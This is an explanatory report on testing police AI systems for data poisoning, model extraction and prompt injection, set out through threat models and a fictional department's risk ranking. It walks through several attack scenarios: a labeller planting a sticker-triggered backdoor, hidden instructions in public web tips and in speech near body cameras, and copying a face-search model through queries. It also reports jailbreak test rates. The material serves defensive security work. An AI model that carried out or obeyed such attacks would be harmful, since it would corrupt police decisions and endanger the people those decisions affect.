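# Testing police AI systems for data poisoning, model extraction and prompt injection

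## Police AI systems and the three attacks

Police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to read number plates, search for faces, draft reports and sort tips from the public. These systems take in data from cameras, contractors, other agencies and members of the public. Their output can lead an officer to stop a car, visit a suspect or leave a warning unread. A security test shows what happens when someone deliberately abuses these inputs or outputs.

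Police AI systems should be tested separately for data poisoning, model extraction and prompt injection. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, or the records it retrieves, so that it behaves as the attacker wants. Model extraction rebuilds a model's parameters, structure or behaviour from its answers to queries. Prompt injection is text, speech or images that a language model (a program that reads and writes prose) wrongly treats as instructions. All three attacks depend on how data enters and leaves a system, so it helps to trace the data first. A write path is any route by which a person or program can put data into a system, and each of the four systems has more than one.

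### Four systems and their data

In a number-plate reader, a camera photographs each passing vehicle, and software finds the plate, turns it into text and stores it with the time and place. The software then compares the plate with hot lists of vehicles the police are looking for and alerts an officer if it matches. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026) describes these steps. It also states that every US police department serving more than a million people reported using the technology, compared with about 22% of departments overall. By the end of August 2026, an advocacy group's crowdsourced map showed over 137,000 cameras, more than 80% of them attributed to one company, Flock Safety.

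The vendor trains the software that reads license plates. Flock Safety states in its *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025) that it uses under 1% of images for machine learning, removes identifying information from them, and feeds false positives back to improve the system. On a network that size, this is still a lot of images, and somebody has to label them. According to 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI*, the company had workers in the Philippines, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, review and classify footage. People who label the images can alter the training data, so labelling is a possible route for data poisoning.

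Many agencies with Flock cameras check plates against hot lists from the FBI's National Crime Information Center. Flock told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, that local agencies add and remove plates while the FBI curates and distributes the list. Only Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can add entries to the file on immigration violators. A plate that one department enters can therefore set off an alert in another department's car.

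Local rules determine what the officer may then do. Virginia State Police (2025) require officers to check personally that the plate or vehicle matches the database entry behind the alert, and to report any stop that follows. This check catches a misread plate, but it does much less to catch a correctly read plate that should not have been listed, because the alert and the entry will match. The force also encourages officers to radio in, but that helps only if the person who answers checks why the plate was listed.

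Face search starts with a probe image, often a video still of an unknown suspect. Software converts the face into a set of numbers called a template and compares it with templates made from stored photographs. The stored photographs may be booking photos, driving licence photos, visa pictures or images that companies gathered from the internet, as the American defence lawyers' association NACDL explains. In Britain, they are held in the Police National Database, which has more than 19 million custody photos, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

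The vendor trains the model that makes the templates, and the police get a new one only when somebody installs an update, which may take years. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* found the national database still running a version from 2020. The stored photographs change whenever a force adds one, so an attacker can plant something among them far more easily than in the model.

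A facial recognition search produces a list of candidates, which an officer or analyst reviews. The same person may also have picked the still, chosen the database and edited the probe image, so much depends on human judgement both before and after the algorithm runs. Under the Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy*, a result is an investigative lead, not a positive identification. Officers can still visit someone's home because of a lead.

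Report drafting is a newer use, and the best-documented product is Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon. When the officer stops recording, the audio goes to Axon's cloud, where software transcribes it in full. Axon told Police Magazine that the transcript then goes to a large language model with instructions for turning it into a police narrative. The model therefore receives Axon's instructions and the words of anyone who spoke near the camera in the same request.

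The underlying model comes from OpenAI, and Axon built a law-enforcement layer on top of it. In an interview for *Reporting Live*, Axon said that the model does not learn from agencies' data. If so, a department's own recordings cannot poison the model's training. When running, the model receives only the transcript, not the video.

The officer gets a draft with bracketed gaps, edits it, signs an acknowledgement and pastes the text into the report, which supervisors, prosecutors and courts may rely on. EFF found in July 2025 that the draft disappeared once the officer closed the window, and that no log recorded which words came from the software. A tester who suspected that something odd had entered the draft would have had no original to compare with the final report.

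Tip triage determines what investigators read first, and sometimes whether they read it at all. The FBI has scored tips since 2019. The Department of Justice's 2023 inventory of AI uses describes a model that estimates the probability that a tip has lead value from the synopsis of a call or the text of an electronic tip. The model was trained on the past decisions of human reviewers. Reviewers see the highest-scoring tips first, but social media posts reach the review system only if they score above a threshold. An FBI official quoted in FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* said that a human assesses every tip, which is hard to reconcile with the threshold unless posts do not count as tips.

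The Bureau has since added more AI tools, which its director says transcribe calls, summarise the threat and compare it with other open complaints before an examiner looks at it (Washington Examiner, *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*, 2026).

The Department of Homeland Security's inventory entry *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes a commercial language model, bought through the software company Palantir, that writes a short summary of each web tip ICE receives and recommends a case category from a fixed list. The model had no further training on agency data. Analysts read the summary before they read the tip. They can then query law enforcement and immigration databases and refer leads for investigation or enforcement, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS revamps ICE tip line*.

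This difference affects how each system could be attacked. If the FBI retrains its scorer on newer decisions, anyone who can influence enough of those decisions can influence later scores. ICE's tool can't be influenced this way through agency data, but it processes any text that a stranger enters in a web form.

### The attacks in NIST's terms

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2025, classifies attacks by when they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Any sensible test starts with a threat model, which combines these four details with who the attacker might be.

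Attacks can happen during training or deployment. The attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong answers (an integrity violation), or get restricted information out of it (a privacy compromise). With generative models, which produce text or images, a fourth goal is to get round the limits on misuse. The attacker's access can range from control over the training data, the model or its source code down to query access, which means sending inputs and seeing answers. The attacker's knowledge can range from white-box (knowing everything about the system) through grey-box (knowing part of it) to black-box (knowing little or nothing).

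White-box tests assume more knowledge of the system than most attackers will have. Vassilev and colleagues justify them as a way to measure the worst case and try out defences. They also class adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their attack to get around it, as white-box attackers.

In NIST's scheme, data poisoning happens at the training stage and requires control of some of the training data. The attacker may want to make the model generally unreliable or to make it get a few chosen cases wrong. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a dishonest labeller could give the wrong plate number to every training picture that shows a certain bumper sticker. A model that learned from enough of those pictures might misread any car with the sticker and read every other car perfectly, so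 ordinary accuracy checks would be unlikely to find the backdoor. The attacker has to control something about both the training pictures and the car that later drives past.

NIST's definition of poisoning covers only training data, which seems too narrow for police systems. A false hot-list entry can get an innocent driver stopped without any change to the model, so it makes sense to count corrupted records as poisoning too. Evasion is a different attack, in which someone alters an input, such as a plate or a photograph, to fool a trained model.

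Model extraction happens after deployment and may require only query access. NIST classes it as a privacy attack, though a traditional security specialist would call it an attack on confidentiality. A contractor with a login to a face search service could submit thousands of photographs, keep the candidate lists and train a copy on them. Fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the original, measures the extraction's success. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible, and that attackers settle for a different model that performs about as well. They add that extraction is often a step towards other attacks. For example, the contractor could test altered photographs on the copy, where no police log would record the attempts.

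Prompt injection also happens at deployment, and it can serve any of the goals. It is indirect when it arrives inside material the model is meant to process. This is the main concern for police because the public supplies so much of that material. For example, a tipster might add a line to a web tip telling the software to file the tip under a minor category. ICE's fixed list of categories would help a little because the model could not invent a new one, but it could still pick the wrong one, and no such list limits what it writes in the summary.

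Background speech can also end up in a police draft. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), drawing on local television news, describes a case in Heber City, Utah, where a body camera picked up a Disney film and the drafting software produced a report in which the officer turned into a frog. This was accidental, but a test can determine whether the model would also follow instructions spoken in the background. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal.

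Attack names vary between documents. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts attacks by technique into eleven types, and its prompt injection type covers six separate NIST entries. A contract should therefore specify which list it follows.

### How a system can pass a penetration test and still fail

People use the word "test" for several different exercises. An audit checks a system against stated criteria, with evidence that a third party can review. For example, an auditor might check that every plate search has a username and purpose on record. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break a system's security within an agreed scope and time.

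A red team plays the attacker in an authorised test. The exercise usually starts from a goal an attacker would have, such as getting police to overlook a particular tip. The team can look for any permitted way to achieve it, including through procedures and people. Written rules of engagement specify the permitted targets, methods and times, along with contacts and conditions for stopping.

Accuracy and bias evaluations do not test how a system performs under attack. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), for example, measured how often the face search algorithm in the Police National Database was right and whether that varied between demographic groups. It found that the software misidentified Black and Asian people, and women, at significantly higher rates than white men. This finding is important, but it does not show what would happen if someone planted photographs in the database.

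Real records complicate this testing. Criminal justice information, the US term for FBI-provided data such as biometrics and case histories, is subject to mandatory security rules. Harmful tests therefore belong on a test twin, an isolated copy of the system filled with synthetic data. On a live system, a team may have permission to plant a harmless, marked record, called a canary record, and track how far it spreads.

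A competent team could spend two weeks on a conventional penetration test of a tip line, a plate reader network and a face search service, and correctly report strong passwords, patched servers, sound encryption and no unauthorized access. The test would still miss all three attackers, because it looks for ways to break in and none of them broke in. The labeller with the bumper sticker already had permission to label pictures, the contractor had a login, and the tipster sent text through a public form meant for that purpose.

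Vassilev and colleagues make much the same distinction. They leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity and cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. A buyer can include the three attacks in the scope of a penetration test, but should probably assume they are not included unless it asks for them.

Cryptographic resilience is how well keys, encryption, signatures and tamper-evident logs hold up under attack. A plate reader would lack it if anyone who unbolted the camera could copy its signing key, because they could then sign false sightings with a genuine key.

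Logical resilience is how well a system's rules about who may write, instruct, search and decide hold under attack. Draft One provides a mild real example of such a rule failing. According to records obtained by EFF, Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had on at least three occasions let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting AI drafts unread. The rule that an officer reads the draft first failed without a leaked key, an encryption failure or an outside attacker.

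The two also differ in how much a passed test shows. Cryptographers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, but nobody has comparable proofs for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. They are referring to information-theoretic proofs, which most everyday encryption lacks because it rests on problems that mathematicians only believe to be hard, but the contrast still holds. Most defences for models are adopted because they seem to work, and a new attack can defeat them, so a good test result is evidence only about the attacks tested.

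### What the public can see

A search found no published test of a police AI system that covered all three attacks. Police forces and vendors may have run such tests without publishing the results, so this is only weak evidence that none have been done.

Accuracy tests of police AI are better documented than tests for these attacks, at least in Britain. The government published the National Physical Laboratory's findings on the Police National Database, which the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes as critical national infrastructure. The laboratory used a similar method to test the algorithm behind a new national face-matching service, and the Home Office has released those results too.

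US authorities have disclosed less. Documents that FedScoop obtained suggest that MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, reviewed the FBI's tip scorer, but the Bureau blacked out much of the material, including a section on "scores". In a legible email from 2019, an FBI technology specialist warned colleagues that two tips in a very small sample "would have been closed in the new workflow", and that the algorithm would not catch everything. The warning was about accidental errors, and nothing in the released text concerns a tipster who is trying to get a low score.

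The gap has grown with the number of systems. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported 139 approved uses at the Bureau, compared with 50 in the inventory it had posted that January. None of the nine high-impact uses then deployed and disclosed had completed the risk management that federal rules require. The Bureau's chief AI officer said a review board handles testing in a variety of environments, which may or may not include attacks. Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* want the inventories to cover training data, testing and error rates, but that list would still leave out resistance to attack.

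The EU-funded STARLIGHT project developed or improved more than 70 AI tools for police. *Transparent, ethical AI tools making sense of massive and heterogeneous data*, the European Commission's account of the project on CORDIS, says that such systems must be protected from manipulation by hackers. The account describes bias measures, legal frameworks and training for officers, but no attack tests.

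Vendors publish some evidence of their security. Flock Safety, for example, lists third-party attestations to SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, two general standards for information security. These audits help a police force judge how well a company protects its servers and staff accounts. The force would need a different test to find out whether a labeller in another country could poison the training data so that its cameras misread a plate.

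## Choosing what to test: attackers, entry points and priorities

A police force cannot test every route into every system, so somebody has to choose. Scoping takes six steps, in this order:

1. List the assets: the models, records and logs worth protecting, and the police decisions that depend on them.
2. List every write path and every query path. A query path is any route by which someone can put a question to a system and see its answer.
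3. Name the attackers.
4. State what each attacker can reach, know and afford.
5. Rank the resulting scenarios by likelihood and harm.
6. Fix the pass criteria before anyone runs a test.

The inventory comes before the attackers because people who start by imagining a hacker tend to list only the routes a hacker would use, and forget the sergeant who can edit the hot list. *AI security testing*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, uses a slightly different order, with risk assessment after the tests. A force needs to assess risk twice, roughly at first to decide what to test, and again with the results to decide what to fix.

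### An example force

Ashmere is a fictional US police department with 400 officers and all four systems. Its 60 plate-reading cameras check passing cars against state and federal hot lists and a local list that 45 sergeants and dispatchers can edit. Its face search runs on a vendor's servers and holds 90,000 booking photos. Twelve Ashmere analysts and a few investigators in two neighbouring departments have logins. Officers wear 250 body cameras, and the audio goes to a vendor's drafting software.

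About 400 web tips arrive each week. A commercial language model gives each one a category, a summary and a place in the queue for two analysts. To do this, it retrieves up to ten earlier tips about the same person or address.

The tip tool has several write paths besides the web form. Call-takers type up phone tips, neighbouring departments forward theirs, analysts add notes, and the vendor's support staff can edit the model's standing instructions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks in critical infrastructure, lists training data, model repositories, stores of retrieved records and third-party components as entry points. It also lists "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. In Ashmere, a detective might paste tips into a public chatbot to save time and copy the answer into the case file.

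Attackers have fewer ways to query the models. Someone who submits a tip sees only a receipt number, so copying the tip model through the public form would be very hard. The face search gives anyone with a login a ranked list of candidates with scores, which is much more useful for copying its model.

### Five attackers

**Suspects and members of the public** need only the access the police already give them. They can fill in a tip form, talk near a body camera or drive past a plate reader. Most have little technical skill and can't see how the software responds, although a defendant will eventually read the police report. These limits don't protect the police much, because instructions to a language model can be ordinary sentences that anyone can copy from the internet. OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers know the published attacks, and to treat the likelihood as high wherever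 attackers have direct access to the input.

**Outside criminals** have to get in first, for example with a stolen password. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, point out that for attackers with access, an ordinary cyber attack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than a mathematical one. A gang member with an analyst's login could upload a different photograph instead of computing a subtle change to the original.

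These attackers may not be amateurs. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The AI company Anthropic counted 482 different attack techniques across accounts that its threat-intelligence team had investigated up to March 2026.

**Foreign states** have the money and time for almost any attack, including one that takes months, but a city department is probably not their main target. The vendor is a better target because it serves many departments, and so is any shared database that Ashmere connects to. A state might also want to learn how its agents could avoid a face match. Ashmere can't pay a red team to imitate a state for a year, but it can test its own connections to shared systems and ask the vendor and the FBI who tests the rest.

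**Police insiders** are easy to overlook because their actions look authorised. A sergeant can put an ex-partner's car on the local hot list, and an analyst can close a tip about a friend. Both know which entries supervisors tend to check. To imitate them, the red team needs an ordinary account, the training manual and written permission to misuse the account. The test also shows how much damage an honest typing mistake could do.

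**Vendors and their contractors** can change things that the force never sees, such as training labels, model updates and standing instructions. A vendor may also have commercial reasons to influence how its software words a report. Even an honest vendor's system could be compromised by one bribed labeller or by a malicious ready-made model that the vendor downloaded in good faith. Smith and Ingram report that Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, hosted more than 100 malicious models in early 2024, and that other models there were exploiting the same weakness a year later.

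### Ranking the scenarios

Ashmere has no record of past attacks, so a detective, a tip analyst, an IT manager and an outside tester agree on scores for likelihood and harm. For likelihood, 1 means less than once a decade, 2 means between once a decade and once a year, and 3 means more than once a year. For harm, 1 means wasted time, 2 means a wrongful stop or a weakened case, and 3 means a wrongful arrest, serious injury or death. They multiply the two scores and call 6 or more high, 3 or 4 medium, and anything less low.

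| Entry point | Attacker | Attack | Consequence for a case or a person | Likelihood × harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tip form | Suspect | Prompt injection | The summary dismisses reports about a violent man as a hoax, and nobody warns his victim in time | 3 × 3 = 9 | High |
| Earlier tips that the tool retrieves | Member of the public | Data poisoning | A string of false tips makes a neighbour look dangerous, and armed officers go to his home | 2 × 3 = 6 | High |
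| Local hot list | Police insider | Data poisoning | An officer lists an ex-partner's car, learns where she drives and attacks her | 2 × 3 = 6 | High |
| Speech near a body camera | Suspect | Prompt injection | The draft leaves out a threat the suspect made, and the case against him weakens | 2 × 2 = 4 | Medium |
| Stored booking photos | Outside criminal with a stolen login | Data poisoning | A search points to an innocent man, and detectives arrest him | 1 × 3 = 3 | Medium |
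| Face search results | Foreign state | Model extraction | An agent tries out disguises on the copy, and a real search then misses him | 1 × 2 = 2 | Low |
| Labels on plate images | Vendor's contractor | Data poisoning (backdoor) | Cameras misread a wanted car that carries a certain sticker | 1 × 2 = 2 | Low |

The bottom row is misleading because the harm score measures how bad one case could be but doesn't count how many cases an attack affects. Suppose that once every eight years someone gets a false line into a draft and the officer signs it. That averages 0.125 damaged cases a year. Now suppose a dishonest labeller succeeds only once in 20 years, but the backdoor stays in the cameras until the model is replaced, and smugglers make 40 trips in that time that should have set off an alert. That averages two missed alerts a year, 16 times as many, from a scenario with half the harm score.

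*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) similarly criticises risk matrices, the grids that combine rough ratings for likelihood and severity, for systematically giving the same rating to risks of very different sizes. OWASP also warns against dismissing rare, high-impact outcomes just because testers seldom observe them. Ashmere should move the labeller up to medium and record why. It probably can't inspect the training data, but it can ask the vendor who checks the labels, and run pictures of cars with stickers on them through a test twin.

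The force should then set pass criteria before it sees any results, because people who choose a threshold afterwards tend to find the result acceptable. For the tip form, Ashmere might decide that, out of 300 test tips with hidden instructions, the tool may wrongly downgrade at most three, none of which mentions a threat to life. It should also require the tool to put at least 98% of ordinary tips in the right category, because a filter that rejected everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. These figures are illustrative, and the right number of trials depends on how sure the force needs to be. OWASP recommends setting minimum coverage in advance too, meaning which routes the team will test, how deeply and with how many inputs.

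### How much to test, and with how much inside knowledge

A team can test one component or the whole workflow. Component tests are easy to repeat and show where a failure starts. If the team sends 300 tips straight to Ashmere's tip tool, it learns how often the model follows a hidden instruction, but not whether an analyst would notice. A workflow test can show this, but it requires a realistic test twin and several shifts of analysts' time. It also allows far fewer trials, and a good result may only mean that the analyst was alert that day.

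*Building Trust in AI Through a Cyber Risk-Based Approach* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, analyses the security of whole AI systems as well as the weaknesses of their components. For a force with a limited budget, the sensible compromise is to run hundreds of trials on the component alone, then give analysts the successful attacks mixed in with ordinary tips.

Whether to test the vendor's model or the force's own configuration depends partly on who pays. The vendor can test its model once for all its customers, using training data that no customer can access. But that test can't cover Ashmere's 45 hot-list editors, its shared logins or its retrieval of old tips. Ashmere can test those itself, but it would still miss a backdoor whose trigger it didn't try.

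The installed model may also differ from the one the vendor tested. To run a model on a small device such as a camera, engineers often compress it, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. Smith and Ingram cite research in which compression triggers the malicious behaviour, so passing tests at full size is weak evidence that the compressed version is safe. A force should ask for tests of the installed version, and for new tests after each update.

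Deciding how much inside knowledge to give the testers is the hardest of the three choices. A black-box test needs little preparation and simulates an outsider using a web form reasonably well, but it simulates an insider poorly because the testers spend much of their paid time discovering what any sergeant already knows. A white-box test usually finds more weaknesses per day, but the vendor has to give access to its model, which may take months to negotiate and may never happen. It also doesn't show whether an outsider could have found the same weaknesses. Grey-box testing falls between the two, and its results depend heavily on which facts the testers get.

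The attacker profile should determine which attacks the tester tries. OWASP gives the example of a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester skips the white-box attack because an attacker would be very unlikely to steal the model, then tries a black-box attack, which fails. But the profile includes a machine-learning expert with several days to spare, so the tester trains a substitute model on a database of horse pictures and prepares attacks on that. Some of these attacks also fool the original model, one of them harmfully, so the system fails a test it would have passed if the tester had stopped after the black-box attack.

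### What the published frameworks add

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is most useful for finding scenarios that the test team has not thought of. EC-Council, a training organisation, counts 170 techniques and 57 case studies in it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added a maturity label to each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly updates and a filter that sorts techniques by this label.

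Ashmere could use the label as a first guess at likelihood, though not a very good one. An attack on a bank's chatbot may never be tried against a police department, and an attack that nobody reports can't be labeled "realized".

ATLAS can also help a team find steps that several attacks share. When MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts without continuous human oversight, it identified chokepoint techniques that attackers rely on. Ashmere's top two scenarios both depend on the tip tool treating strangers' text as trusted input, so testing that step covers part of both.

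The file list of OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* puts threat modelling before testing and divides 32 tests among four families: application, model, infrastructure and data. Tests for prompt injection and model extraction are in the application family, while the test for poisoned training sets is in the model family. A police force that ordered only "model testing" would therefore get tests for only one of the three attacks.

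Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) designed AVISE (AI Vulnerability Identification and Security Evaluation), software for building automated tests that a team can rerun after every update. It is meant for black-, grey- and white-box testing, with a separate foundation for each type of system. Their demonstration covers only jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to break its safety rules. They ran 25 scripted conversations against each of nine models, first with a second model rewriting the attacker's lines in response to the target's replies, and then with the fixed scripts alone. By their manual count, nearly half of the rewritten attacks worked, compared with fewer than one in ten of the fixed ones.

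A police force that budgets only for fixed scripts may therefore get results that make its system look much more secure than it is. The force would still have to write its own AVISE tests for tips, plates and faces. Lempinen and colleagues say that the framework can't yet cover the full security of an AI system, and that human evaluators should use it as an aid.

The fourth framework, *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024), which a journal published in 2026, is on the CORDIS publication list for STARLIGHT, an EU project that developed AI tools for police. The list also includes papers on corrupting data and protecting classifiers, but no title refers to a security test of any of the project's own police tools.

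Camacho and colleagues replace the scores in a risk matrix with probabilities. They draw a system as blocks joined by links, and estimate how likely an attack is to enter at each block and how likely each block is to fail when attacked. They then simulate thousands of attacks and add up the losses. The blocks in the paper are hardware and software, but a force could add a person as a block.

Suppose 60% of attacks on Ashmere's AI come through the tip form, the tool follows a hidden instruction half the time, and the analyst misses the result 40% of the time. The chance that an attack enters through the form and gets past the analyst is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%. A test can replace one of these guesses with a measurement. If it shows that the tool follows hidden instructions only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 2.4%.

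The 60% may change, however. Camacho and colleagues assume that attackers know the defences and choose whichever target offers them the most, so improving the tip tool would lead some of them to target the body cameras or another department instead. This shift, which a risk matrix can't show, is a good reason to redo the ranking after every major fix.

Their worked example is a company that rents out self-driving cars. With only the legally required insurance, the simulation gave a 5% chance of losing more than €1.32 million in a year. The best package of protections cost €2,300 and cut that figure to about €60,000. A €2,950 package left nearly twice the expected loss of the cheaper one. These results depend on the probabilities the researchers put in, and they concede that the method is technical and needs intensive modelling. A department of Ashmere's size should probably use the diagram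 and the idea that attackers make choices, and leave the simulation to a national body that can collect data from many forces.

### Common scoping errors

A common mistake is to test the chatbot but not the records it reads. At Ashmere, a team could type hundreds of hostile tips into a copy of the tool with an empty database, and the tool might handle them all well. But in service the tool also reads up to ten older tips, which this test would not cover. OWASP advises testers to submit their text through the real intake process and confirm that the system retrieves it before checking whether the model acts on it. Testers should also check that deleting or correcting a record changes every copy, since a search index may still hold the old version.

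Some teams test a simpler setup than the one in service. They call the model directly, bypassing the filters, or use a newer version with fewer permissions. The results may overstate or understate the risk to the deployed system, and there is no way to tell which.

Choosing the software first limits the scope of testing to what the software can do. In OWASP's review of testing tools, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox covers model theft through queries but not prompt injection, while Armory, another open-source tool, covers prompt injection but not model theft through queries.

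Scoping documents also tend to list "an officer reviews the output" as a safeguard and leave it untested. OWASP suggests checking whether urgency, confusion or fatigue can make reviewers miss a bad result they would normally catch. At Ashmere, that means giving the two analysts a full week's queue and placing the hostile tips late in the shift.

Finally, if a vendor refuses access, the team may drop that part of the test without recording it. A reader of the final report would then assume that the plate-image labels had passed. OWASP treats an untested intake route as a finding, so the team should record the route and who refused access in the report, and keep the scenario's priority unchanged.

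## Legal duties, permission and safe test conditions

Few rules require a police force to test its AI against data poisoning, model extraction or prompt injection. EU law comes closest, but its duties fall mainly on vendors and do not start until December 2027. American rules require general security checks that a force could pass without testing for any of the three attacks, and Britain relies on voluntary guidance. A force that wants to run these tests will usually need a contract that gives it the right to do so, and permission from everyone whose systems the tests involve.

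### What American rules require

US agencies that handle criminal justice information must follow the FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024). Version 6.1, which took effect in June 2026, appears not to require penetration tests. Version 6.0 rebuilt the policy around NIST's general catalogue of security controls but left out CA-8, the control on penetration testing. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin* (2026) lists the changes in 6.1, and none of them adds CA-8. SaltyCloud's *CJIS Security Policy* (2026), a guide from a compliance-software company, describes 6.1 as a corrections release that keeps the structure of 6.0.

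The omission is probably deliberate. Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing* lists CA-8 in NIST's baseline for high-impact systems, but the FBI's advisory board rates criminal justice information as "moderate".

The policy does require control assessments at least once every three years, in which independent assessors check whether each security control is in place and works as intended. Agencies must also scan for vulnerabilities every month, then fix critical ones within 15 days and low-rated ones within 90. These scans look for weaknesses such as missing patches and open ports, but all three attacks can work without either.

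A force can still argue that the policy implicitly requires attack tests for AI. Assessments must cover controls affected by evolving threats, and the risk assessment must consider unauthorised modification of information. Developers must test what they supply and produce evidence of the results, and the explanatory text mentions that custom software may need penetration testing. A security officer could use this argument to request a budget, but an auditor would struggle to penalise a force that ignored it.

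Auditors also use an older version of the policy. *CJIS Policy & Documents* (2024), a web page that the Texas Department of Public Safety keeps up to date, sets version 5.9.5 as the standard for all audits until 31 March 2027. The rules on control assessments and developer testing took their current form in version 6.0, so a Texas department could be audited in early 2027 without being checked against that form. Both rules are also at the lower priority levels. According to SaltyCloud, auditors can sanction agencies over new requirements at those levels from 30 September 2027.

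Federal agencies must also follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including an impact assessment, testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. The memorandum does not specifically require tests for poisoning, extraction or injection. It applies to the FBI and ICE, except for national security systems, but not to a city department such as Ashmere.

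### What European and British rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises the threats it covers as data and model poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality breaches. The law therefore names data poisoning, and model extraction fits under confidentiality breaches. Prompt injection isn't listed, but it resembles adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model err.

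The wording leaves gaps that matter to police. Like NIST's definition, it limits data poisoning to training data, so corrupted police records may not count as poisoning. It also calls for resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which is unlikely to include a sergeant with a valid login.

A buyer should also check what a vendor means by "robustness". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use the word for resistance to both accidents and attacks. Article 15 of the Act covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another. A vendor's robustness report might therefore cover only accidental problems, such as muddy number plates, and leave out attacks.

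Article 15 requires a result but does not prescribe a test. Article 9 requires providers, usually the vendors, to test high-risk systems before they go on the market. The tests must use metrics and thresholds chosen in advance and show compliance with requirements that include Article 15.

All this applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Most police examples come from Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, but not every law-enforcement system is on it, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out. The four systems come out differently:

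- Face search is the clearest case. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* shows remote biometric identification under the biometrics heading, so a reader who checks only the law-enforcement heading would miss it.
- Tip triage depends on what the tool does. The law-enforcement entries in Statewatch's *Annex I*, a civil liberties group's summary, include assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. European Commission guidance puts a tool that estimates domestic violence risk from restraining orders, social services records and other data in this group. The guidance also denies it the Act's exemption for lower-risk systems, because it profiles people. A European version of Ashmere's tip tool, which combines several tips about one person, should probably get the same treatment.
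- Report drafting probably falls outside. One entry covers tools that "evaluate the reliability of evidence", in the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, and a drafting tool turns speech into prose without rating it.
- Plate readers identify vehicles, so they probably fall outside as well, unless police use the sightings to profile drivers.

The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Plenty of older guidance still gives the original date.

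Older products have even longer to comply. Under the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026), a system that was on the market before the new date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, vendors and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A system counts as on the market from the date the first unit of that model went on sale. A force could therefore buy a face search product in 2029 that nobody has had to test under the Act, provided the vendor first sold it in 2026 and has not redesigned it since.

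Vendors may also offer a certificate under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products. High-risk AI that meets that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but only as far as the vendor's declaration of conformity covers it. The buyer should ask whether the declaration covers training data and model queries or only ordinary software flaws.

The UK has no equivalent of Article 15. Its data protection law obliges police to keep personal data secure, which implies some testing but doesn't specify what kind. The government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) is more specific and, as written, covers the three attacks better than the FBI's compulsory policy does. Under the code, developers should test before release and operators before deployment, preferably with independent testers who know AI. The code mentions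 data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as risks, and says developers should check that a model's outputs don't let users reverse-engineer it.

### Who can give permission

A police chief can authorise tests only of what the force owns and controls, and cannot consent on behalf of a vendor, cloud host or partner agency. Testers who rely on the chief's signature alone may commit a computer crime against one of those organisations, even though the police hired them.

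| What the test touches at Ashmere | Who must agree | What could go wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Tip form, analysts' queue and local hot list | The police chief, and the city's IT department if it runs the servers | IT staff treat the test as a real break-in and shut the form |
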